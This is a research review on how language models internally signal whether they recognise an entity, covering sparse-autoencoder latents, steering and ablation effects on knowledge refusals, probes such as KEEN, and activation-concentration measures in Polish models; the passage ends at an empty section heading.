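Suppose a latent is active on 70% of unknown players and 5% of known ones. Its score for unknown players is 0.65. If it scores 0.50 for films, 0.45 for cities and 0.55 for songs, its lowest score is 0.45. Another latent might score 0.90 for players but only 0.10 for songs, perhaps because it responds to obscure sportsmen. To find latents that work for every type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues chose the one with the highest minimum:

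$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_{l,\,j}\;\min_{t}\; s^{\text{unknown},\,t}_{l,\,j}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $j$ the latent and $t$ the type of entity. They chose the known-entity latent the same way. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since those respond to much more than names.

The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that work across all four types were also in the middle layers. The two that Ferrando and colleagues chose are in layer 13 (known) and layer 15 (unknown). They respond to small changes in a name:

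| Known-entity latent active | Unknown-entity latent active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |

These labels may include lucky guesses, so the researchers also checked the latents without using the labels. They ran the models on 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, when, they say, the models' training data ends.

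| Share of new songs on which the latent was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

In every model, the unknown-entity latent was active on far more of the new songs than the known-entity latent was. But in Gemma 2 2B the unknown-entity latent was inactive on 47% of them, so its inactivity is poor evidence that the model has learned about a song. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have been in the training data. A new song can also share its title with an older one or with a common phrase.

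### Effects on refusal

Ferrando and colleagues use the term "knowledge refusal" for a chat model declining a question because it lacks information, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They then steered the activations at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

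Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost all questions about every type of entity. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it declined to discuss without steering. Steering this strongly might change the answers whatever the direction, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength as a baseline.

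The opposite intervention removes the direction from the model. For every weight matrix $W$ that adds to the activations, they computed

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1. This subtracts the part of each row of $W$ that lies along $\mathbf{d}$. If a row is (3, 4) and $\mathbf{d}$ is (1, 0), the new row is (0, 4). Afterwards, no layer can write anything in the unknown-entity direction, and the model refused far fewer questions.

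The SAEs were trained on the base model, which Google had not fine-tuned for conversation, so the direction existed before the model learned to refuse as a chat assistant. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

The effects were weaker in the larger models. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

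### Effects on attention and on stated knowledge

The same latents also affect recall. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found a recall mechanism much like the one Geva and colleagues described for older models, in which attention heads in later layers extract attributes from the name. (Each layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel.) For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B promoted tokens such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

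Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name, even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. To test whether other directions would do the same, the researchers compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the entity latent changed attention significantly more than the random latent did.

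| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-entity latent with the second-highest separation score did better than the top-ranked one, with significant differences in nine of ten comparisons. The score measures only how well a latent sorts entities, so the top-ranked latent need not have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. These attention results also fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that attention to the name distinguishes correct answers from errors about people the model knows little about.

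Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model scored "Yes" higher than "No" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced the lead of "Yes" for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent slightly increased it for unknown ones. A model can therefore have an internal signal that separates known from unknown entities fairly well and still misreport which names it recognises.

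### A separate latent for uncertainty

Models sometimes give wrong answers instead of refusing. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that predict these errors in chat models. They discarded refusals and read the activations at a marker between the question and the answer. An activation there can combine information about the entity with information about the requested fact, unlike an activation at a name that precedes the question.

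The labels were "correct" and "wrong", not "known" and "unknown". To rank the latents, the researchers compared each one's average value for the two kinds of answer, using a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}/n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

$\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers. They used average values instead of the share of active cases because uncertainty may vary in degree.

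The best latent in Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller model than those in the Gemma 2 experiments, separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The test covered films, cities and songs but left out players, because the model refused almost every question about them. In ordinary text, the latent was active on passages about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

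An AUROC of 0.73 leaves many errors undetected, and some of that score may reflect familiarity with the entity. The wrong answers involved both known and unknown entities, and a latent that responded only to unfamiliar names would detect many of the errors about unknown entities.

### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how recognition and refusal might be connected in their chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how internal features, which are similar to SAE latents, activate and inhibit one another while the model processes a prompt. According to their account, refusal is the default:

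1. Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the entity, features for that entity activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the features in the first two steps, and the model can answer.

When Claude is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the third step does not occur, and Claude apologises that it has no record of such a person. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". When the researchers boosted the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features for the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

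This mechanism can fail because step 3 depends on the name, while the question may be about a fact the model never learned. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude refuse. For a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features were active, and Claude said it could not confidently name a paper. A familiar name can therefore make an invented answer more likely by suppressing the refusal, which would help explain why Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations were mostly about well-known people.

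The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal values.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for a similar circuit in the base version of that model, which has no default refusal. It used transcoders, networks that resemble SAEs but imitate the output of an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation. The author took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin and added them to the prompt about Batkin:

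| Strength | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |
| 10× | 0.6% | course |

The post takes this as evidence that entity-recognition features are enough to cause a hallucination. But features specific to Jordan probably include some that represent basketball, so adding them may have transferred a fact about Jordan to Batkin rather than made Batkin seem familiar. Claude's random choice of sport is better evidence for the role of recognition, because the features that produced it did not determine which sport it would name.

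The author also found no compact recognition circuit in control experiments. Removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had almost the same effect. Another 106 features were active for three known people and for none of the unknown entities. Removing them made less difference than removing a random set about five times as large.

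### A neuron for familiar word pairs

An earlier stage of recognition is easier to trace. *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, also a forum post, describes a neuron (a single MLP unit) in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Its activation is typically about 2.0 on familiar two-word names such as "Harry Potter" and close to zero on unfamiliar ones.

Most of the difference comes from one attention head. At the second token of a familiar pair, this head attends strongly to the first token, so the neuron receives information about both tokens at once. When the pair is unfamiliar, the head spreads its attention over about five preceding tokens.

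Because the mechanism is so simple, the author could search for familiar pairs without running the model on any text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The search had two steps:

1. From the head's weights, calculate how strongly the second token of each pair would attend to the first, and keep pairs far above the average. About a million remained.
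2. Calculate how much each remaining pair would contribute to the neuron's activation, and keep those above a threshold.

The resulting list includes "Hong Kong", "Tony Blair" and "Elizabeth Warren". The author estimated by eye that at least half of the pairs were real. The errors include "Marshall Kong", "Serge Johnson" and "Quant Lynch", and a famous surname often appeared with about five wrong first names. One likely reason is that the head must represent all the pairs with a rank-64 matrix, which is too small to store an exact list. The neuron may also respond to any common first name.

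Some correct entries, such as "ice cream", "real estate" and "mutual fund", are not names of particular things. The neuron seems to detect words that often occur together, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned any facts about an entity. The author leaves open whether later layers correct its mistakes.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) instead looked in the early layers for neurons that each respond to one particular entity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same neuron responded to an acronym and its full form, and one neuron likewise responded to "Paris" in several scripts. The spellings differ greatly, so a detector of familiar strings would not explain these results. In Qwen3-8B, the method again identified neurons in early layers for all 200 entities tested, but only 42 passed a strict filter for inclusion in tests that activated these neurons artificially.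 Suppressing the neuron for London affected answers about London more than answers about Paris, though the effect was less clean than in similar tests on Qwen2.5.

### Familiar entities or familiar strings

The middle-layer latents could have the same weakness as the GPT-2 neuron. "Angry Men" follows "12" far more often than it follows "20", so the latents might only measure how predictable each name is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by comparing each latent's activation on a token with the probability the model gave that token, across a large sample of web text. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.067, so they concluded that predictability alone cannot explain the latents.

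A small correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a latent that is rarely active cannot correlate strongly with a property of all tokens. If the latent is simply on or off, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens on which it is active, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the token probabilities, and $\Delta$ is the difference in average probability between tokens where the latent is active and tokens where it is not. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens, so the square root is about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 then means that $\Delta$ is nearly 0.9 standard deviations. By this estimate, the tokens where the latent is active are much more predictable than the rest.

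This does not prove that the latent measures predictability, because the last token of a famous name is easy to predict and a latent for recognition would show the same difference. A better test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable. Predictability is a less likely explanation for the unknown-entity latent in the same model, since the correlation for that latent was almost exactly zero.

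The latents might also respond to how typical a name looks. Wilson Brown is a counterexample, since both parts of the name are common and the unknown-entity latent was still active, but it would take many such names to rule out this explanation. The frequency of a name is harder to separate from recognition, because a model usually learns about an entity from texts that contain its name. Aliases can help, since an entity the model knows well may have a second name that rarely appears in text.

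Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, used aliases to test the known-entity latent. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered questions about an entity more accurately when the prompt used its common name than when it used a rare alias. Che and Li then ran the model on the alias prompt with the latent set to its value from the common-name prompt. Accuracy did not recover, so raising the latent to its value for a familiar name was not enough to help the model retrieve facts about the entity.

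### Steering beyond the normal range

Another objection to the steering experiments is that Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the whole activation vector. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin without steering. At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it described him as a soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word. The objection applies less to the attention experiments, which used a strength of only 100 for the Gemma models.

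A strong enough push could cause refusals through a pathway that the model does not normally use. To test this, Che and Li changed each latent only to values that it takes on real prompts. They paired each question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one and exchanged the latent's values between the two. Let $A$ be the average rate at which the model abstains. Its first subscript gives the kind of question ($k$ for known, $u$ for unknown), and its second gives the kind of question that the latent's value comes from. The two measures are then

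$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A_{ku} - A_{kk}}{A_{uu} - A_{kk}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{A_{uu} - A_{uk}}{A_{uu} - A_{kk}}$$

The denominator is the normal difference in abstention between the two kinds of question.

Suppose a model abstains on 70% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. If setting the latent to its "unknown" value on questions about known entities raises abstention to 16%, $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 6/60, or 0.1. A value of 1 would mean setting the latent this way reproduces the whole difference.

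Che and Li confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering with the unknown-entity latent causes refusals. But changing that latent's value within its normal range barely affected abstention. Swapping either latent's values between paired prompts transferred only a small fraction of the normal difference in abstention. The method can detect effects at normal values, since it found one for a separate direction that controls refusal.

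Che and Li changed one latent at the last token of the name, while Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction from the weights, which affects every token and every layer that writes to that direction. This difference may explain why Che and Li's results seem to conflict with the sharp drop in refusals that Ferrando and colleagues found. Other components of the model may use the same direction later in the prompt, at the positions that determine whether it refuses. Both findings are compatible with the weaker claim that refusal depends on this direction somewhere in the network, but not mainly on this latent at the name.

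The SAE might also have split a broader recognition signal among many latents. Che and Li therefore tested a second kind of direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, inserting the "unknown" value had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. This would happen if other parts of the activation carried the same information. Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse, which would happen if the direction contributed to refusal but could not cause it alone. Recognition therefore seems to play different roles in refusal in the two models, even though both separate known from unknown entities.

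### Newer models

Replications on models from 2025 and 2026 support the existence of a familiarity signal better than they support any particular latent. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) studied twelve chat models from four families, including Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Probes could separate real from fabricated Polish names in all four families, but only Gemma-4-12B refused questions without intervention. Qwen3-14B answered questions about obscure Polish entities confidently and almost always incorrectly. A model can thus represent a name as unfamiliar without having learned to refuse questions about it.

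In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a single familiarity direction in layer 30 raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and lowered them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. The drop for unknown entities is much larger than the slight reduction Ferrando and colleagues obtained with the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. But steering shows only that the direction can control refusal, so Che and Li's objection applies here too.

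Brzezinka also examined refusals without steering. Gemma-4-12B refused to answer about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with the weakest familiarity signal. A measure of that signal separated refusals from answers with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and fabricated athletes, the same signal predicted refusals little better than chance (about 0.6), although late-layer activations still predicted them. Familiarity may therefore influence whether refusal becomes a possibility, while something else determines whether the model refuses when it does not recognise a name.

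Che and Li cite a replication on Qwen models by Vicentino (2026), in which steering a single feature did not make the model's confidence more accurate, but removing several features increased hallucination. They also cite Galeone and colleagues (2026), who found that the direction that best detects fabricated entities can differ from the one that best controls refusal. A direction found for one purpose may therefore not work for the other.

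Outside researchers cannot inspect the internal workings of the latest commercial models, but the models' answers show some of the same confusions. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5.1% of invented names, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20%. When a name was a slight variation on a real public figure's, Claude matched it to that figure 66% of the time. That may be what the user wants if the name is a misspelling, but if it belongs to someone else, the model would supply facts about the wrong person.

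## Methods for testing whether a model recognises an entity

Researchers can test whether a model recognises a name by finding latents with a sparse autoencoder, but some simpler tests use only the model's answers, and others use its activations. Nobody can look up which entities a model has learned about, so researchers check each test against a substitute, such as whether the entity exists, how famous it is, or how many questions about it the model answers correctly. These substitutes can classify the same entity differently. There are many real villages that a model has never learned about, so a test that perfectly separated real villages from fabricated ones would have to be detecting something other than recognition.

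### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask about a name and count how often the model declines. Bang and colleagues ask about invented animals, plants and medicines, and about businesses, events and products that language models made up. One prompt asks for information about the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They score a model by the share of invented names it accepts.

Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PhantomBench* from more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, which they made by recombining pieces of real ones. "Methods in Intelligent Human", for example, comes from the names of conferences. They removed any name that appears in Dolma, a collection of web pages, papers and books with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The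 result depends on the wording because the second question presupposes that the thing exists. It also depends on the model, since Gemma 3 12B failed to decline 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%.

A low failure rate can simply mean that a model declines often. Jung and Gonen found that models that decline most on invented concepts also tend to decline more on real ones. A test of recognition therefore needs the refusal rate $r$ for both known and unknown entities. If refusal is the only signal, its AUROC is

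$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + r_{\text{unknown}} - r_{\text{known}}\right)$$

Suppose one model declines 95% of questions about unknown entities and 90% of those about known ones, while another declines 60% and 5% respectively. The first model makes up fewer answers, but its AUROC is 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the second.

Refusals can also follow a policy that has little to do with recognition. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real Polish athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of those about real Polish cities. Brzezinka attributes this to caution about biographies.

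### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The researcher samples several answers, has another language model group those that mean the same thing, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all five answers about a woman call her a swimmer, the entropy is 0. If three call her a swimmer, one a judge and one a novelist, it is 0.95. Five different answers give the maximum, $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

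Repeated sampling assumes that recalled facts stay the same from one sample to the next, while guesses vary. But GPT-2 XL gives consistent answers about invented people, so guesses can be stable too. Refusals are also a problem, because five refusals mean the same thing and would have an entropy of 0, just like five identical facts.

A cheaper test does not need an answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* uses the average log-probability of the tokens in a name:

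$$\text{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

$L$ is the number of tokens, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Across 22 models, this score's Spearman correlation with Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. However, the score measures how predictable the name is as text, so a common first name followed by a common surname can score well even if the model has learned nothing about the person.

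### Predicting accuracy from the name

A model may have learned one fact about a person or fifty. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, try to measure this with a probe called KEEN, which predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model will answer correctly:

1. They run the prompt "This document describes" followed by the name, and take the activations at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model.
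2. They rescale each number to lie between 0 and 1 across entities, then average the three layers into one vector $\mathbf{z}$.
3. They calculate $f(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{z})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training chooses the weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to minimise the squared difference between this score and the model's actual accuracy.

The test used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. On entities absent from the probe's training data, the correlation between the accuracy the probe predicted and the model's actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68 for six models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Pythia. The probe accounted for between a third and a little under half of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy on five questions is a noisy measure, so even a perfect estimate of what the model knows would not reach a correlation of 1.

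KEEN also predicted how many claims Wikipedia would support in a model's biography of a person, with correlations of 0.66 for Vicuna-13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia-12B. Page views did much worse in both tasks, but this comparison used raw counts, which a few very famous entities dominate. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic scale, the correlation between page views and the accuracy of Vicuna's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's. KEEN still did better in the other comparisons.

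To test whether KEEN scores follow changes in the model, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of these other entities, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, but it returned to within 0.01 of its original level when the researchers took the activations from a middle layer and bypassed the later fine-tuned layers. So KEEN seems to measure what the activation still contains, even if the model no longer produces it.

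The probe could also be using the type of entity. A version that reads activations as vocabulary tokens gave positive weights to "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". Gottesman and Geva interpret such tokens as signs of subjects the models know well. But questions about films differ from questions about politicians, and some have answers that are easier to guess, so a probe could predict accuracy partly from the type alone. Testing it on entities of one type, all with the same questions, would separate the effect of type from that of knowledge.

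### Measuring how concentrated the activations are

KEEN needs hundreds of entities with marked answers. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), Brzezinka tested a measure that needs no training. The idea behind it is that recalling something activates a few neurons strongly, whereas making something up spreads the activity over many. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures this concentration:

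$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in one layer's MLP, and $p_i$ is its share of the total squared activation. If a layer has four neurons and their activations are all 2, each share is 0.25 and the IPR is 0.25. If the activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first neuron's share is 0.75, the other three have shares of 0.083 each, and the IPR is 0.58. The inverse, 1/IPR, is the effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is low when activity is concentrated.

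The study used four Bielik models, which are trained mainly for Polish. Each prompt contained a "Who is …?" or "What is …?" question in Polish and an instruction to answer in one sentence. Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt rather than of the name, because an invented name may end in a rare fragment with unusual activations. The table gives the AUROC for separating famous from fabricated names, first for the better of the two concentration measures and then for a linear probe trained on the same distinction.

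| Model | Athletes | Cities | Writers | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.96 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 |

Each concentration score is the best of 64 to 120 candidates, one for each of two measures at each of the model's 32 to 60 layers. With only 84 names per comparison, the best of so many candidates will score well by chance. To find out how well, Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels 10,000 times and picked the best layer and measure again each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the best score was below about 0.70 to 0.72, so a real signal has to beat that level rather than 0.5. The equivalent level for the probe was 0.72 to 0.74. When he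 chose the layer and measure on half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, concentration still scored 0.93 to 0.97 on average.

The measure needs no training, but choosing the layer requires some labelled names. Which measure worked better varied by model. For athletes, entropy did at least as well as IPR in the three smaller models, but in the largest, entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 and IPR 0.97. These AUROCs count a separation in either direction, so a high score does not by itself show that famous names produce more concentrated activity.

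### Controlling for names and templates

Name length separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.68. For writers and musicians, length alone scored about 0.50 while the concentration measures still scored 0.95 to 0.98, so length cannot explain the result. Fabricated names may still look odd in ways that token counts don't measure, so the study also includes obscure real people, such as lower-league athletes. The table shows how well concentration separated these athletes from the famous and fabricated ones.

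| Model | Famous vs obscure | Length alone | Obscure vs fabricated | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Famous and obscure athletes all have real names, so artefacts of made-up names cannot separate them. The test is cleaner in the two larger models because length did not help distinguish the two groups there.

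If the signal reflected only recognition, obscure and fabricated names should be nearly indistinguishable, since the models have presumably learned little about either. The 1.5B model's 0.70 is no better than what shuffled labels can reach, but the larger models scored higher. They may detect something unusual about invented names, or they may have seen some of the obscure ones. Brzezinka treats these scores as an upper limit on how much the form of the names contributes to the main result. This isn't quite right for the two smaller models, because their fabricated athletes' names are about as long as the obscure ones but longer than the famous ones. Comparing fabricated names with obscure ones therefore leaves out a difference in length that the main result includes.

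Prompt templates can also distort a probe's results. Probes trained on one group of people, such as writers, worked almost perfectly on another, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. Probes trained on cities did much worse on people, with a low of 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model. But the prompts for cities began with "What is" and those for people with "Who is". To remove this difference, Brzezinka reran cities and writers with the question "What do you know about …?" Probes trained on writers then scored 0.999 or 1.000 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities had scores on writers ranging from 0.98 in the smallest model to 0.82 in the largest, so the template does not fully explain why they did worse on people.

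In a later experiment, Brzezinka asked the question in English and left the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other, but these tests reused the names from training. With new names, the Bielik probes kept 98% to 100% and the Gemma-4 probes only 74% to 93%, so some of the apparent transfer in Gemma-4 depended on reusing the training names.

### Recognised names and wrong answers

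This signal almost never leads the Bielik models to refuse or hedge. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 126 athletes from each model. Of these 2,520 answers, only two were refusals and one was hedged, although two thirds of the athletes were obscure or fabricated. Counting refusals would therefore suggest that these models recognise everyone. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times for 24 of the 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. By the formula above, these refusals separate fabricated from famous athletes with an AUROC of only 0.70.

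Recognition also did not reliably predict correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about famous athletes under a strict rule and a lenient one, and an athlete counted only if all five answers passed. The strict rule rejected any answer with a factual error and made no allowance for answers cut off at 64 tokens. Under the lenient rule, an answer had to get the athlete's identity and sport right and invent no major achievements.

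| Model | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The 1.5B model described no famous athlete without error under the strict rule, even though its activations separated famous from fabricated athletes almost perfectly. In a typical mistake, it correctly identified Robert Lewandowski as a footballer but credited him with a world championship he never won. Correct answers rose sharply with model size, while familiarity scores stayed close to 1. Famous and fabricated names are too easy to tell apart for this comparison to show whether recognition also improves with size.

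Separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder. For the 11B model under the lenient rule, concentration reached 0.68, slightly less than the 0.70 from the entropy of the first answer token. A probe reached 0.93, but there were only nine wrong answers. For some other models and thresholds, the probe scored lower than with shuffled labels.

Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy detects correctness better than concentration does, because it separated correct from wrong answers with AUROCs of up to 0.87. That figure covers all 126 athletes, however, while the results for concentration cover only the 42 famous ones. For the 11B model under the strict rule, 19 athletes count as correct. If the other 107 count as wrong, 84 of them are obscure or fabricated. A detector that perfectly separated these 84 from the famous athletes, but could not tell right from wrong among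 the famous, would score

$$\frac{84}{107}\times 1 + \frac{23}{107}\times 0.5 \approx 0.89$$

Recognition alone could therefore produce a score as high as semantic entropy's. Semantic entropy scored only 0.71 to 0.83 on the easier task of separating famous from fabricated athletes. All four models also had lower average entropy for fabricated athletes than for obscure ones, meaning their answers about the fabricated athletes were more consistent.

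### Degrees of fame

Famous and fabricated names are the extremes of familiarity, and a test can also include names in between. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and divided each category into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia. The least-viewed group includes articles with no views in a year. He added 240 fabricated names with matching token counts, so that length alone could not distinguish them from the real ones.

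He trained a probe for each of twelve models to separate the three most-viewed groups from fabricated names, then measured how well the probe's score followed page views among all real names. The last two columns of the table describe the largest model in each family. The AUROCs in those columns come from a separate probe trained on all ten groups and tested on new names.

| Family | Models | Correlation with page views | AUROC, real vs fabricated | Correct answers, most-viewed group |
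|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (trained for Polish) | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 | 68% |
| PLLuM (adapted to Polish) | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 | 43% |
| Gemma-4 (multilingual) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 25% of those it answered |
| Qwen3 (multilingual) | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.86 | 16% |

Size does not explain the difference between families, since Qwen3's correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. PLLuM allows a more direct comparison because its developers built on existing models. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model based on it, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in its PLLuM version. Further training on Polish text probably caused these increases, although PLLuM's instruction tuning may also have contributed.

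The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 show the risk of using fabricated names as the only test. Their probes separated real from fabricated names well, but scored famous people hardly higher than people whose pages get almost no views. If the models recognised the famous names and not the obscure ones, the scores should rise with page views. If they recognised very few of the names, the probes had little recognition to detect. Either way, the results suggest that the probes relied heavily on the form of the names. A classifier given only short sequences of letters reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the same task, so spelling could account for much of the probes' 0.86 and 0.87. Brzezinka acknowledges that he did not control for letter sequences or for how common the parts of each name are.

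Semantic entropy separated the real from the fabricated names poorly, with AUROCs of 0.75 for Bielik-11B and 0.48 to 0.59 for the other three large models. This was expected because most of the real names were obscure and the models guessed about them too. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers about real entities more consistently, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81 for all four models. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.91 for Qwen3-14B to 0.41 for Gemma-4-12B, but both extremes are unreliable. Qwen3 gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 entities, and the judge usually marked Gemma-4's refusals as correct, so unfamiliar names often led to answers that were marked correct.

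Steering Gemma-4-12B along its familiarity direction could cause refusals or remove them. When Brzezinka removed them for unknown athletes, the model invented fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal in Polish, but they garbled every answer at the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect. This shows that strong steering alone does not cause refusals, but it does not rule out that other meaningful directions would. A direction built from some of the athletes distinguished known from unfamiliar athletes among the rest with an AUROC of only 0.80, so a direction can completely control refusal without being an especially good test of recognition.

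### Reading the difference between two names

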